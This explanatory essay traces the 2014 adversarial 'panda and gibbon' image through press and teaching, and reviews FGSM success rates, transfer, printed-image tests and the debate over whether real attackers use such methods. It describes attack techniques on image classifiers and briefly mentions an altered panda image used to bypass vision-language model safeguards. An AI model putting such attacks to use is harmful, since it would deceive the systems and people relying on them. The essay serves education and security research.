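Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, from 2016 or later, is one of the few large-magazine articles to print the panda, though not as its main example. The first picture shows a building that a network labelled an ostrich, and Goodfellow talked about a school bus and an ostrich in his interview with the magazine. Much of the article concerns driverless cars. It quotes the Columbia security researcher Allison Bishop, who doubted that a car's low-resolution camera would pick up such slight distortions on a sign.

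The panda was more prominent in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a post of 24 February 2017 by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others, where it is the first example. The second is a photograph of a washer, altered so that a classifier labelled it a "safe" even after the picture was printed and photographed again. The third is a stop sign that an attacker might alter with stickers or paint so that a self-driving car misreads it. The post recommends adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers can work on in the short term. It does not mention linearity, which Goodfellow had called their primary cause just over two years earlier.

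Wired moved from the panda to cars even faster. In a passage that Slashdot reposted in December 2017, the magazine wrote that a mix-up between a panda and a gibbon may seem "low stakes", but a similar attack could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

By then the press was also using other examples. Researchers at MIT had made a 3D-printed toy turtle that a Google classifier labelled a rifle, and Fortune (2017) used it to discuss airport scanners. Quartz's *There’s a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* combined the turtle with the school bus and the ostrich. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* discussed a cat labelled "guacamole" and a printed patch that makes a network detect a toaster. TechYes (2017), in what appears to be a copy of a report by The Verge, led with the turtle and mentioned a panda only in passing. In the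 MetaFilter thread *No This Isn't About Knitting* (2017), one reader was already waiting for a YouTube video that would secretly make Amazon's Echo order a million staplers.

The panda reached a headline in May 2018, when Richbourg's *'It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon'* (2018) appeared on the national security site War on the Rocks. Richbourg, a retired army officer at the Institute for Defense Analyses, warned against expecting too much of AI and compared the enthusiasm of the time with two earlier booms that had ended in funding cuts. He first used the 58 percent answer to show that a network cannot explain its conclusions, a problem unrelated to tampering, and only then described the altered picture.

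Two explanatory articles followed in 2019. Jain's *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks*, written for KDnuggets, kept the exact percentages. MIT Technology Review's *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* opened with a different diagram of the same sum, using another photographer's picture of a panda. It printed the original figure only after describing stickers that had confused a self-driving car and Tesla's Autopilot.

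In 2020, TechTalks published *What is adversarial machine learning?*, and The Next Web, a larger technology site, reposted it under the same title nine days later. Bekk's company blog used the figure in *What do we say to our robotic overlords* (2021), part of a seasonal series. Nature (2024) opened an article about attacks on the models behind systems such as ChatGPT by suggesting that the panda could be AI's "most famous failure".

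In October 2025, *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, cited the panda and a stop sign as two well-known cases. The article also describes a different attack, with no gibbon involved, in which Ashwinee Panda and colleagues altered a "classic panda image" to bypass the safeguards of three vision-language models.

The panda now appears in study material as standard knowledge. A Chinese-language IBM explainer, online in January 2026, includes it after a stop-sign example. In August, 6r556ox (2026) posted *騙過 AI 眼睛的特殊貼紙* ("The special stickers that fool an AI's eyes"), study notes for the CompTIA SecAI+ security certificate, on a Taiwanese site. 6r556ox also starts with a stop sign, then calls the panda the most famous example, and ends with a practice question in which the words "one step" identify the answer as FGSM.

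### What the writers changed

| Account | Retelling | Original | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow, 2015 | 60% and 99% | 57.7% and 99.3% | No |
| A summary of several papers, 2017 | 59.7% for "panda" | 57.7% | No |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Attacker aims for "gibbon" | Nobody chose "gibbon" | Yes, slightly |
| TechYes, 2017 | Panda becomes a "pickup truck" | Panda becomes a "gibbon" | Hardly |
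| Richbourg, 2018 | 0.04% of pixel values changed | Practically all changed | Yes |
| Jain, 2019 | Researchers at Google and NYU | Three researchers at Google | No, but the credit is wrong |
| MIT Technology Review, 2019 | Image credited to Goodfellow and OpenAI | Made at Google | No, but the credit is wrong |
| The Next Web, 2020 | "Object detection algorithm" | Image classifier | Hardly |
| The Next Web, 2020 | Trial and error | One calculated step | Yes |
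| Bekk, 2021 | "0.7% noise" | Each number moves by up to .007 | Only if taken as a share of the pixels |
| IBM, 2026 | Such inputs fool any deep-learning system | One network | Yes |
| 6r556ox, 2026 | 98% for "panda" | 57.7% | Yes |

Jain probably got the credit wrong because he mixed up the panda paper with the 2013 ostrich paper, which came partly from Google and New York University, although his source line names the right paper. MIT Technology Review most likely got its credit wrong because it took the image from OpenAI's post. Many writers also date the finding to 2015, the year of the conference, though the panda paper first appeared in December 2014.

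Most of the altered percentages are harmless, but 98 percent for "panda" is misleading. It presents a low-confidence correct answer as almost certain and hides the odd fact that the network had much higher confidence in its wrong answer. The Next Web and IBM leave out the panda experiment's percentages, but both convey that fact in words.

Richbourg's mistake is more serious because it reverses the way the method works. He explained 0.04 percent as 400 pixels in a million, so his readers would imagine a few altered dots. FGSM relies on changing almost every number in the image by a small amount. In the earlier worked example of a weighted sum, doing so moved the total by 5.3. Changing only 0.04 percent of the numbers, about 60 of them, by the same amount would move it by about 0.002. He may have misplaced a decimal point, since one level of brightness in 256 is about 0.4 percent of the range,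 and then mistaken a limit on the size of each change for a count of pixels.

Popular Science gave a similar impression by comparing an image to a scatter plot with one point per pixel and telling readers that attackers need to change only "a small minority" of the points. Some attacks work that way, but the one that produced the panda image did not. Bekk's "0.7% noise" is ambiguous. As a measure of strength it is roughly right, though .007 is only 0.35 percent of the full input range if that range is −1 to 1, which best fits the original caption.

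The Next Web described a trial-and-error method in which an attacker makes small adjustments to an image, runs it again, watches the confidence scores and repeats. Someone might attack a model that way without seeing its internal values, but Goodfellow and colleagues had those values and needed only a single step. The article's sample scores are also impossible for GoogLeNet, whose scores add up to 100 percent. The article gives "panda" 90 percent, "gibbon" 50 and "black bear" 15, a total of 155. Calling GoogLeNet an object detector is a less important error, because a detector also marks where each object is, but its mistake about the panda would be just as strange.

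When IBM writes of fooling "any" deep-learning system, it confuses FGSM with the images FGSM produces. An attacker can apply the method to any network whose gradient is available, but each image is made for one network and may not fool another. The method can also fail, especially against an adversarially trained network. IBM's explainer later describes adversarial training as an effective but costly defence.

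Popular Science made a similar but smaller leap when it reported that Goodfellow's network most often classified random noise as a horse. Goodfellow had told KDnuggets that "one network we tested" labelled roughly 70 percent of noise samples as horses. But the CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* most often labelled noise as a frog and never as a horse.

OpenAI's post describes an "attacker" adding a perturbation calculated to make the panda look like a gibbon. This is odd because Goodfellow co-wrote the post, and the original calculation only pushed the answer away from "panda". The rest of the post also describes attacks as aiming for a particular wrong answer, such as altering a picture of an aeroplane to push the answer towards "cat", so Goodfellow and his co-authors may have wanted one simple explanation throughout. The 2026 exam notes call the attacker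 a hacker, although the experiment was done by three researchers testing their own employer's network.

### A new explanation for the panda

MIT Technology Review kept the picture but replaced the explanation with one based on a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that networks rely on faint patterns that people do not notice. The magazine stated as fact that, for the panda, the network had found pixels that occurred more often in gibbon photographs, and so "isn't misbehaving". Ilyas and colleagues had not shown this for the 2014 image.

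The magazine also called the patterns misleading and said they do not carry over to other contexts. The experiment it had just described suggests the opposite, because a network trained on altered images of dogs labelled as cats later recognised real cats. A reader would conclude that the network had learned accidents of its training data, when the surprising result was that the patterns were useful.

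The comparison between adversarial examples and optical illusions passed through several accounts almost unchanged. In February 2017, OpenAI described adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines". TechYes called them "optical illusions for computers" that November, Jain used the same idea in 2019, and Communications of the ACM closely repeated OpenAI's wording in 2025. In 2015, Goodfellow had used the comparison to make the opposite point, that these images do not work as illusions for people.

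### What survived and what disappeared

These accounts can show that a particular change had happened by a certain date, but not how common it was, because they are not a random sample of everything published on the subject. Ten of them retell the 2014 result within a full article: those by Goodfellow, Popular Science, OpenAI, Richbourg, Jain, MIT Technology Review, The Next Web, Communications of the ACM, IBM and 6r556ox. The table counts only what these ten state in their text, not numbers inside a reproduced image.

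| Element | Accounts out of ten |
|---|---|
| Panda and gibbon | 10 |
| A change that people cannot see, or barely can | 10 |
| About 99% confidence in "gibbon", or "nearly 100%" | 5 |
| 57.7% confidence in "panda", exact or rounded | 3 |
| The argument about linearity | 2 |
| GoogLeNet by name | 1 |
| Epsilon | 1 |
| "Nematode" | 0 |

Two accounts on KDnuggets, for readers who build neural networks, kept the linear argument, as did one in Code Words, whose readers are programmers. Of the ten accounts, only the exam notes mention epsilon, in a short description of how FGSM works. Writers for general readers mostly kept the parts that need no mathematics.

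## Why did this picture become the standard one?

Goodfellow and colleagues gave no reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for using a photograph of a panda, and people who later borrowed the figure rarely said why they chose it. The best evidence comes from comparing the panda with images that could have taken its place. Several features make the panda easy to teach with, but a later picture of a pig has all of them, so appearing earlier probably helped the panda too.

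### The other candidates

The ostrich figure appeared in 2013, a year before the panda. It shows several unrelated photographs, each followed by a picture of the change and then an altered copy. No ostrich appears in any of the images, so they don't show what went wrong. Viewers need the caption to learn that the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich and that the middle column shows the changes at ten times their real strength. Lecture slides from the University of Washington explain both points before turning to the panda.

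The fooling images of December 2014 show static or bold patterns, each labeled with the name of an object. A teacher who uses one has to explain a label for an object that isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues admitted that people who know the label can often find a hint of the object in the pattern, so a class may start arguing about whether the network was partly right. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* contrasts the 2013 team's search for the smallest change that alters the label with Nguyen and colleagues' search for the largest change that leaves it the same.

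When she was director of DARPA, Arati Prabhakar showed a picture that needs almost no explanation. Pomerleau, a reporter for the defence site C4ISRNET, describes it as a baby holding a toothbrush, which a machine identified as a baseball bat. The machine's mistake is an ordinary error, not an adversarial example.

The stop sign and the turtle are physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers look like arbitrary vandalism, so viewers need to be told that a program calculated the pattern. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles. A single photograph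 could show a lucky angle, so their main figure shows many poses and a footnote links to a video. The University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also gives students a video link alongside the turtle.

A picture of a pig is the closest match to the panda. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), notes on a lecture Aleksander Mądry gave at MIT in March 2018, uses it as the first figure. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, shows a picture classified as a pig with 91 percent confidence. After speckle multiplied by 0.005 is added, it is classified as an "airliner" with 99 percent confidence. The two pigs look identical to a viewer, who needs the same explanation as for the panda.

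### Four explanations

The panda figure is laid out as a sum, shows two photographs that look the same, and gives percentages with its labels, and the method behind it fits on one line. Each of these features could have helped it spread. The table shows which of the images share them, judging each image by its best-known form.

| Image | Laid out as a sum | Matching original and copy | Confidence given | Short recipe |
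|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostriches, 2013 | Nearly | Yes | No | No |
| Fooling images, 2014 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Panda, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toothbrush | No | No | None reported | No attack |
| Stop sign, 2017 | No | No | No | No |
| Turtle, 2017 | No | No | No | No |
| Pig, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sum is a smaller innovation than it looks. The ostrich figure already showed the original, the difference and the result in that order. The panda figure reduced this to one row and added a plus sign, an equals sign and the factor .007. Still, with those signs a viewer can see how the panels are related without a caption. Teachers seem to value the layout, since they keep it when they use other images. The pig is one example. Another is a set of slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, which applies the layout to a street scene with a green traffic light and even keeps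 the ".007".

The matching photographs let viewers supply the right answer themselves, and many retellings rely on this. Jain told readers that "you and I can clearly tell" that both are pandas. Hand, in *Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote next to the figure that GoogLeNet gets the image wrong but a human gets it right. In *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 Toronto lecture, Michael Guerzhoy and Lisa Zhang asked the class what some pictures showed before introducing the idea of an adversary. All ten popular accounts compared earlier also kept the point that people can't see the change, or barely can. Viewers' ability to supply the right answer helps explain why the panda did better than the fooling images, where they have no answer of their own to compare with the network's. It can't explain why the panda did better than the ostriches, which work the same way.

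The percentages seem to be useful but not essential. Only half of those ten accounts kept the figure of about 99 percent for "gibbon". The fooling images had even higher percentages, up to 99.99, and did not become the standard picture. The ostrich images are still used, although they have no percentages. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* introduces the subject with them and does not print the panda. Percentages let a writer point out that the network was more confident when it was wrong, but the size of the difference depends on the photograph. One later version of the pig, in *Adversarial Examples and Robustness* (2022), goes from 98.6 percent "pig" to 99.0 percent "airliner", which leaves almost no contrast.

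The short recipe probably mattered most in teaching. The University of Washington slides use the panda in an exercise where students find an image that raises the network's error for "panda" without changing any pixel value by more than a set amount. A student can solve that in one step with FGSM, whereas finding the ostrich images took a long search. A code example in an Apache software repository, also called *Adversarial Examples*, cites the 2014 paper and stresses how easy it is to generate images that a network gets wrong and a person gets right. Readers of the popular accounts saw little of this, since only one of the ten mentioned epsilon.

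The recipe works on any photograph, so teaching it doesn't require the panda. *Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a short online lesson, starts with a photograph of a pig, which a freely available network labels "hog", the name on the ImageNet list. The panda had the advantage of appearing in the paper that introduced the recipe.

### Timing, luck and animals

The pig image has all four features, so comparing it with the panda holds them roughly constant. Calling a pig an airliner is also a more absurd mistake than calling a panda a gibbon, since pandas and gibbons are both furry animals. If design alone decided which image became standard, the pig should have done at least as well as the panda. By 2018, however, the panda had been in a major textbook for two years, and Elsayed and colleagues were already calling it "a canonical example". *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*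 introduces the pig by saying that most machine-learning researchers have probably seen a picture like it. Gu (2021) based his lecture *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness* on Mądry and Kolter's tutorial but explained the idea with a panda. One lecturer's choice proves little, but we would expect it if people use the picture they already know.

The ostrich images came before the panda but did not become the standard picture, so coming first was not enough by itself. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, prints an altered image from the 2014 paper and even credits Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with originally discovering the phenomenon, which Szegedy and a larger team had reported a year earlier. The comparison supports a modest conclusion, that the panda was the first image to combine all four features and became familiar before another image did the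 same. We can only guess how much each feature contributed, because all four appeared together in one figure.

The choice of animal may also have helped. Most people recognise a panda at once, and "gibbon" is an amusing word, but I know of no study that tests whether either mattered. The title of *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) mainly shows that the joke was familiar by then. The paper evaluates AdvEx, a visual tool for learning about these attacks, and its user studies and expert interviews found the tool effective and enjoyable.

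The turtle offers a better hint that subject matter counts. Athalye and colleagues also printed a baseball that the same classifier took for an espresso, and they picked both wrong labels at random. They photographed each object 100 times:

| Object | Labelled as intended | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

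The turtle labeled "rifle" appeared in the news and on many slides, but the baseball labeled "espresso" did not. A rifle is more alarming than a coffee, and that label happened to be chosen at random. But the turtle also fooled the network more reliably and appeared in the paper's first figure, so we can't attribute its fame to the label alone. Similarly, Eykholt and colleagues used a single sticker to make a network label a microwave "phone", and that image is much less familiar than their stop sign.

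Some creators of the rival images explained their choices. Szegedy and colleagues said they picked their photographs at random. Eykholt and colleagues gave four reasons for choosing road signs: signs are so plain that changes are hard to hide, viewing distance and angle vary on a road, signs matter for safety, and an attacker who cannot get into a car's computer can still reach a sign. These reasons concern the difficulty and relevance of the experiment rather than how memorable the picture would be.

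### What the panda gets across

A classifier with a high test score can still fail when someone makes a tiny, carefully chosen change to its input. The panda picture makes this vivid because viewers can see for themselves that the change is tiny, even though they can't see the network's error. Mądry and Kolter made the same point with a chart of falling ImageNet error rates, followed by the pig under the heading "ML Predictions Are (Mostly) Accurate but Brittle".

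Their slides also give the mathematics. An ordinary test estimates the average error over images drawn at random,

E[*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)],

where E means the average and *J*, as before, is the network's cost on image *x* with correct label *y*. A test against an attacker estimates

E[max *J*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*)],

where the maximum is over every perturbation *η* that the rules allow. The second average can never be lower than the first if "no change" is among the allowed perturbations, and it can be very much higher. A network can have a low average cost even if there is a disastrous image right next to each test image, because random test images almost never land on one. Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". They also cite a theorem about an artificial data set in which a single training example is enough for a classifier that is more than 99 percent accurate,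 while a robust classifier needs many more examples just to do better than chance.

One photograph can't establish that neural networks are fragile, because it contains no test score. The 2014 paper's error rates on clean and adversarial digits are stronger evidence, but they are easy to forget. The two pandas let people see what an adversarial error looks like.

The figure also correctly shows that such failures don't look like human ones. Prabhakar made the same point with the toothbrush, saying that when the best systems fail, "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". Her picture is a rather weak example, because a toothbrush in a baby's fist is a long thin object with a handle, and someone who glanced at a blurred copy might take it for a toy bat. Nobody with time to look would call the altered panda a gibbon. *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a 2019 Nature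 feature reprinted by Portside, describes the fooling images and then reports Yoshua Bengio's remark that researchers expected stupid mistakes from these systems but were surprised by the type of mistake. Bengio later discussed a case closer to the panda, an altered picture of a lion that a network labels a library. He explained that a person still sees the lion because people recognise an animal by its ears, tail and mane and ignore incidental details.

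The panda figure is less clear about the difference between a chosen change and a random one. Its speckle looks like static, and the figure doesn't include a panda with random static of the same strength, which the network would probably still have called a panda. Mądry and Kolter addressed this by writing "noise (NOT random)" under the speckle. The 2013 paper's comparison of random and adversarial changes to handwritten digits shows the difference much more clearly.

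### Where other images work better

The stop sign illustrates physical danger better than the panda does, because a car that ignores one can hurt people, while mistaking a panda for a gibbon harms nobody. The Nature feature opens with a self-driving car that speeds through a junction because of four small rectangles on a stop sign, then says that this has not happened. Its illustrated examples include the stop sign and wavy lines that a network classified as a penguin, but it never mentions the panda. The stickers on the sign are in plain view, so the image also shows that an attack need not be invisible. Eykholt and colleagues designed them to pass for graffiti, which people notice and then disregard. The stop sign can exaggerate too, because the team attacked classifiers it had built itself, not a working car.

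Unlike the panda, the turtle shows that an attack can survive a change of viewpoint. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reproduces the turtle image and concludes that attacks are "a real concern" in the physical world. The panda would be a poor choice for that argument because, according to Elsayed and colleagues, it has only a limited ability to fool the network once someone rotates or otherwise transforms the image.

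A fooling image is the right example for showing that a classifier will name an object where there is none. The toothbrush suits a warning about everyday mistakes, since nobody caused the error on purpose. The ostriches are more convincing to a sceptic who suspects that the panda was a lucky hit, because they show the same failure on one randomly chosen photograph after another.

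## What does the picture leave out about attackers and failure rates?

The panda figure shows one successful attack, so readers can't tell from it how often the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fails, or what an attacker would need in order to use it against another organisation's system. Researchers have since answered much of this through testing, but they still disagree about whether anyone outside a laboratory would attack this way.

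### How often does one step succeed?

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet photographs altered by FGSM with an epsilon of 2 to 32 levels out of 255. The paper does not name the network in that sentence, but its experiments use Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. After ordinary training, Inception v3 got 21.6 percent of clean images wrong, so the attack added roughly 41 to 47 percentage points. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* repeats the 63 to 69 percent range without the error on clean images, so its readers cannot tell how much error the attack added.

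Other results in the paper compare clean and altered images on the same network. The "many steps" attack in the table recalculates the gradient after each small step and moves the image towards the label the network gave the lowest probability.

| Inception v3, first choice wrong | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.2% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
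| Many steps | 21.7% | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The clean error rates differ slightly because the team tested the network at different points in its training. Based on these numbers, FGSM, the method behind the panda figure, made the network mislabel at least 47 to 52 percent of the photographs it had labelled correctly.

Lengthening the step eightfold, from 2 to 16 levels, raised the error by only 4 percentage points. If the labels' scores changed linearly over that whole distance, the longer step should have changed the predicted label of many more photographs, so this is further evidence that the linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate as the step grows. The many-step attack failed on fewer than 1 in 100 images at 16 levels.

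None of these tests used a change as small as the panda's, which was probably about 0.9 of a level. Redgrave and Czajka found that a change of 1 level was enough to ruin a network's accuracy, but they used far more thorough attacks.

An error rate also counts mild and absurd mistakes equally. ImageNet's labels include many dog breeds, so an attack that accepts any wrong answer may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. In a test on 1,000 photographs at 16 levels, Inception v3's five best guesses still included the correct label for 54 percent of the images altered with FGSM, compared with about 94 percent of clean images in the main experiment.

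### What the attacker in the figure had

Goodfellow and colleagues had several advantages as attackers. They could read GoogLeNet's internal values, change every pixel in the photograph, and feed the result directly into the network without a camera. They also didn't need the network to choose a particular wrong label.

Causing any wrong label can be easier than causing a particular one, but how much easier depends on the system. A spam filter has only two labels, so any mistake it makes on a spam message is the one the spammer wants. With face recognition, it is much harder to be mistaken for a particular employee than to be misidentified as just anyone. The error rates above count every wrong label as a success, even for the many-step attack, which aimed at a chosen label.

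### Attacking a model without reading it

In 2015, Goodfellow listed as a myth the belief that an attacker must have access to the model. He replied that attackers can train their own model, make adversarial examples for it and use them on the model they cannot reach. This relies on transfer, which means that examples made for one model also fool another. Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four ImageNet networks by altering images with one network, at an epsilon of 16 levels, and testing them on the others. The networks were two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting values, a variant of Inception v3, and the newer Inception v4.

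| Attack | Error of the network attacked | Error of the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 45–55% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 73–79% | 40–51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 99–100% | 27–35% |

The attack that most damaged the network it was designed against transferred worst to other networks. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22 percent of clean images, so an error rate of 27 to 35 percent under this attack means that it largely failed to transfer. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps may be fitted too closely to one network's internal values. FGSM, a cruder method, transferred best, roughly doubling the error rate of networks it was not designed against.

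These conditions favour transfer, since the networks were closely related and trained for the same task. The attacks also used a large epsilon. Raising it from 8 to 16 levels increased the number of images that transferred by more than 20 percent, but increased the number that fooled the original network by less than 1 percent. An attacker who relies on transfer because they cannot read the target model therefore has good reason to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice than the panda's.

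Some attacks need neither a gradient from any model nor control of every pixel. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes one by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel, though it may change that pixel a great deal. The attack starts with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, then makes random variations and keeps those that work better. It judges them only by the percentages the network returns. Su and colleagues reported success on 70.97 percent of their test images.

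### Printed on paper and photographed

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the image reaches the model through a camera. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a handheld phone, in ordinary indoor light and from almost straight on. They cropped out each picture automatically and gave it to Inception v3. For each value of epsilon, they used 102 randomly chosen photographs. The table gives their results for FGSM.

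| Epsilon | Clean prints labelled wrongly | Altered prints labelled wrongly | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 34.3% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| 4 levels | 27.5% | 47.1% | 46.7% |
| 8 levels | 29.4% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| 16 levels | 20.2% | 63.6% | 12.5% |

The last column shows what share of the images that fooled the network in digital form were labelled correctly after being printed and photographed. Each row has its own random sample, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear. At 16 levels, the error rate on attacked prints was still 43 percentage points higher than on clean prints. At 2 levels it was only 11 points higher, and the panda image was changed by less than 1 level.

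The many-step attack towards the least likely label did much worse. With pixel changes of up to 4 levels, Inception v3 misclassified 90.2 percent of the attack's digital images but only 24.2 percent of the photographed prints, close to the 23.2 percent for photographed prints of clean images.

A real attacker would not pick photographs at random, so Kurakin and colleagues also ran tests on only those images that had already fooled the network with at least 80 percent confidence. The panda would easily meet that threshold. With FGSM at 16 levels, 94.9 percent of these images still fooled the network after printing, and at 2 levels about half did. Selecting images did not help the many-step attacks, which often survived printing less well than they had with randomly chosen images.

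The team also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them too. They gave no success rate for this demonstration, but it combined transfer between models with input through a camera, so the attackers had neither the app's internal values nor a way to feed it digital images directly.

Later work reports less success with the simple attack on printed images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that such prints seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat of the 2016 experiment with six images and 113 photographs taken on a newer phone. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM perturbations of 2 to 16 levels, and the network labelled the pictures correctly. Attacks succeeded when they calculated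 the perturbation using the network's outputs for the photographed prints, and in many cases the network then labelled no pictures correctly. Six images are too few to overturn the 2016 rates, but in both experiments printing was a serious obstacle to small changes.

### Would anyone attack like this?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences protect against an attacker who does not exist. Goodfellow was one of the five authors. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers: the attacker receives a photograph picked at random and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. They then looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and could not find a convincing one. In the situations they did find, attackers have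 much more freedom:

| What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input undetectably | None found |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Supply any input that looks ordinary | Wearing a disguise to get past cameras and guards |
| Supply any input that carries certain content | Sending spam or malware |
| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

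People who watch a pirated boxing match want to see the fight and do not mind if someone has cropped the picture or filmed it off a television to get past a copyright filter. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

An attacker also has little reason to alter a stop sign subtly, because someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A safe driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some of them over. Drivers might also alter their number plates to fool traffic cameras, but Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a clear spray that makes the photograph unreadable would be simpler, and would also work when a person checks the picture.

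An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model makes a mistake. Inception v3 got 21.6 percent of clean ImageNet photographs wrong, so this would take fewer than five images on average. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it in a similar way with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Any defence that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered images makes this attack easier.

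Evidence from computer security supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In a February 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and finding no real incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a detector that a company was using to catch phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

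Neither search could have found every attack. A database of reported incidents will miss attacks that nobody noticed, and invisible changes are meant to go unnoticed. The phishing sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded an attack that produced a confident wrong answer, as the panda did. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit on a slide near the end of the talk, where they respond to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot read those models or easily send them test queries.

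Surveys of practitioners are more mixed. *Ares* (2022) cites one in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them, and one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do to their systems. The answers showed that all six of the best-studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, were possible in practice. But research often assumed that attackers had more access than companies gave them. Companies usually either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access, and many published attacks need more queries than a company would allow.

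The participants came from social media, online communities and the researchers' contacts, so they may not be typical. Grosse and colleagues also mention reports of real attacks that evade a model by altering its input. This doesn't contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, who doubt that attackers use gradients, not that people try to fool machine-learning systems.

### Why test tiny changes at all?

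According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 team meant small perturbations as a "toy problem" that would be easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems, not as a model of real attacks. Scoring is easy because a sufficiently small change should never alter the correct label. An altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so a researcher can test a network on 50,000 altered images without paying anyone to label them. With larger changes, someone must check whether the picture still shows a panda.

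Another reply is that an average error rate is the wrong measure when someone gains from the errors. In 2015, Goodfellow gave the example of a spammer. He added that a filter does not solve the problem by leaving suspicious messages unclassified, because the spammer would still gain from them.

Goodfellow kept to this view in 2018, in a dissenting passage in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. His co-authors held that a classifier that makes more mistakes on the inputs an attacker may use should generally be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes usually matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether many models share them. FGSM produces only a tiny fraction of possible images, yet an attacker who uses it will very probably find an error in most undefended models.

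How much protection is worth paying for depends on how often attackers turn up and what they do. The results for Inception v3 allow a rough calculation. Adversarial training cost the network 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gained it 44.4 points against a one-step attack at 16 levels. If a share *p* of all images comes from such attackers, the training pays off when

44.4 × *p* > 0.8 × (1 − *p*),

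that is, when attackers supply more than about 1.8 percent of the images. Against the many-step attack, the cost was 0.9 points and the gain only 0.8, so attackers would have to supply more than half the images. This counts every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true, but it shows that the case for a defence can depend almost entirely on the assumed attacker.

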